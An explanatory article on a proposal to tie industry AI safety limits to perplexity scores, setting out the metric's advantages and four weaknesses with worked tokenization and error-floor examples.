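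OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date. The proposal so far supplies a unit of measurement but not a baseline. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

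The unit has some advantages. A model can't make the test useless by getting every answer right, because no model predicts text perfectly. A developer can also measure perplexity before giving the model any tools or users. If an agreed limit moved from 0.70 to 0.68, everyone could see that it had become looser.

Pachocki's post lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. One is that developers use different training data and test sets, so their scores are hard to compare. They also split text into tokens differently, which adds to the problem. Suppose two models predict a 400-byte passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead gives 0.2 for both (about 0.29 bits per byte).

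Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare their models directly. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The scores were comparable because Microsoft's model splits text the same way OpenAI's does. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that other developers might need to report bits per byte and use different test sets. An independent body would probably have to keep a shared test set secret so nobody could train on it.

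This weakness matters less if a company uses perplexity only to compare its new models with its old ones. thezvi thinks scores from a single company would still be useful for this. But he notes that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected its graph for the change. A reviewer therefore needs to know that the measurement stayed the same, even when comparing models from one company.

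Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. A limit of 0.70 would be like giving the pump's 100 litres a second without stating the heat load. Reviewers could tell whether a model had crossed the limit, but not what the model could do or which safeguards it needed. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

Perplexity also doesn't measure progress that comes after a model's initial training. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart. A reviewer who relied on perplexity alone would have found almost no reason to reassess GPT-5.2. This is probably the most serious of the four weaknesses for a baseline.

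The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable, so no model could reach zero. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of a model's avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger jumps in ability, so equally spaced limits might not represent equal increases in risk.

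Microsoft supports publishing the scores, but The Vanguard USA (2026) found no other developer described as agreeing to Pachocki's proposal. A company could still use perplexity in its own baseline now, as one trigger for a new assessment. For example, it could assess a model whenever its log-perplexity was at least 0.02 lower than that of the last model assessed. It would need separate triggers for new tools, longer reasoning and further training, because perplexity wouldn't reflect those changes.
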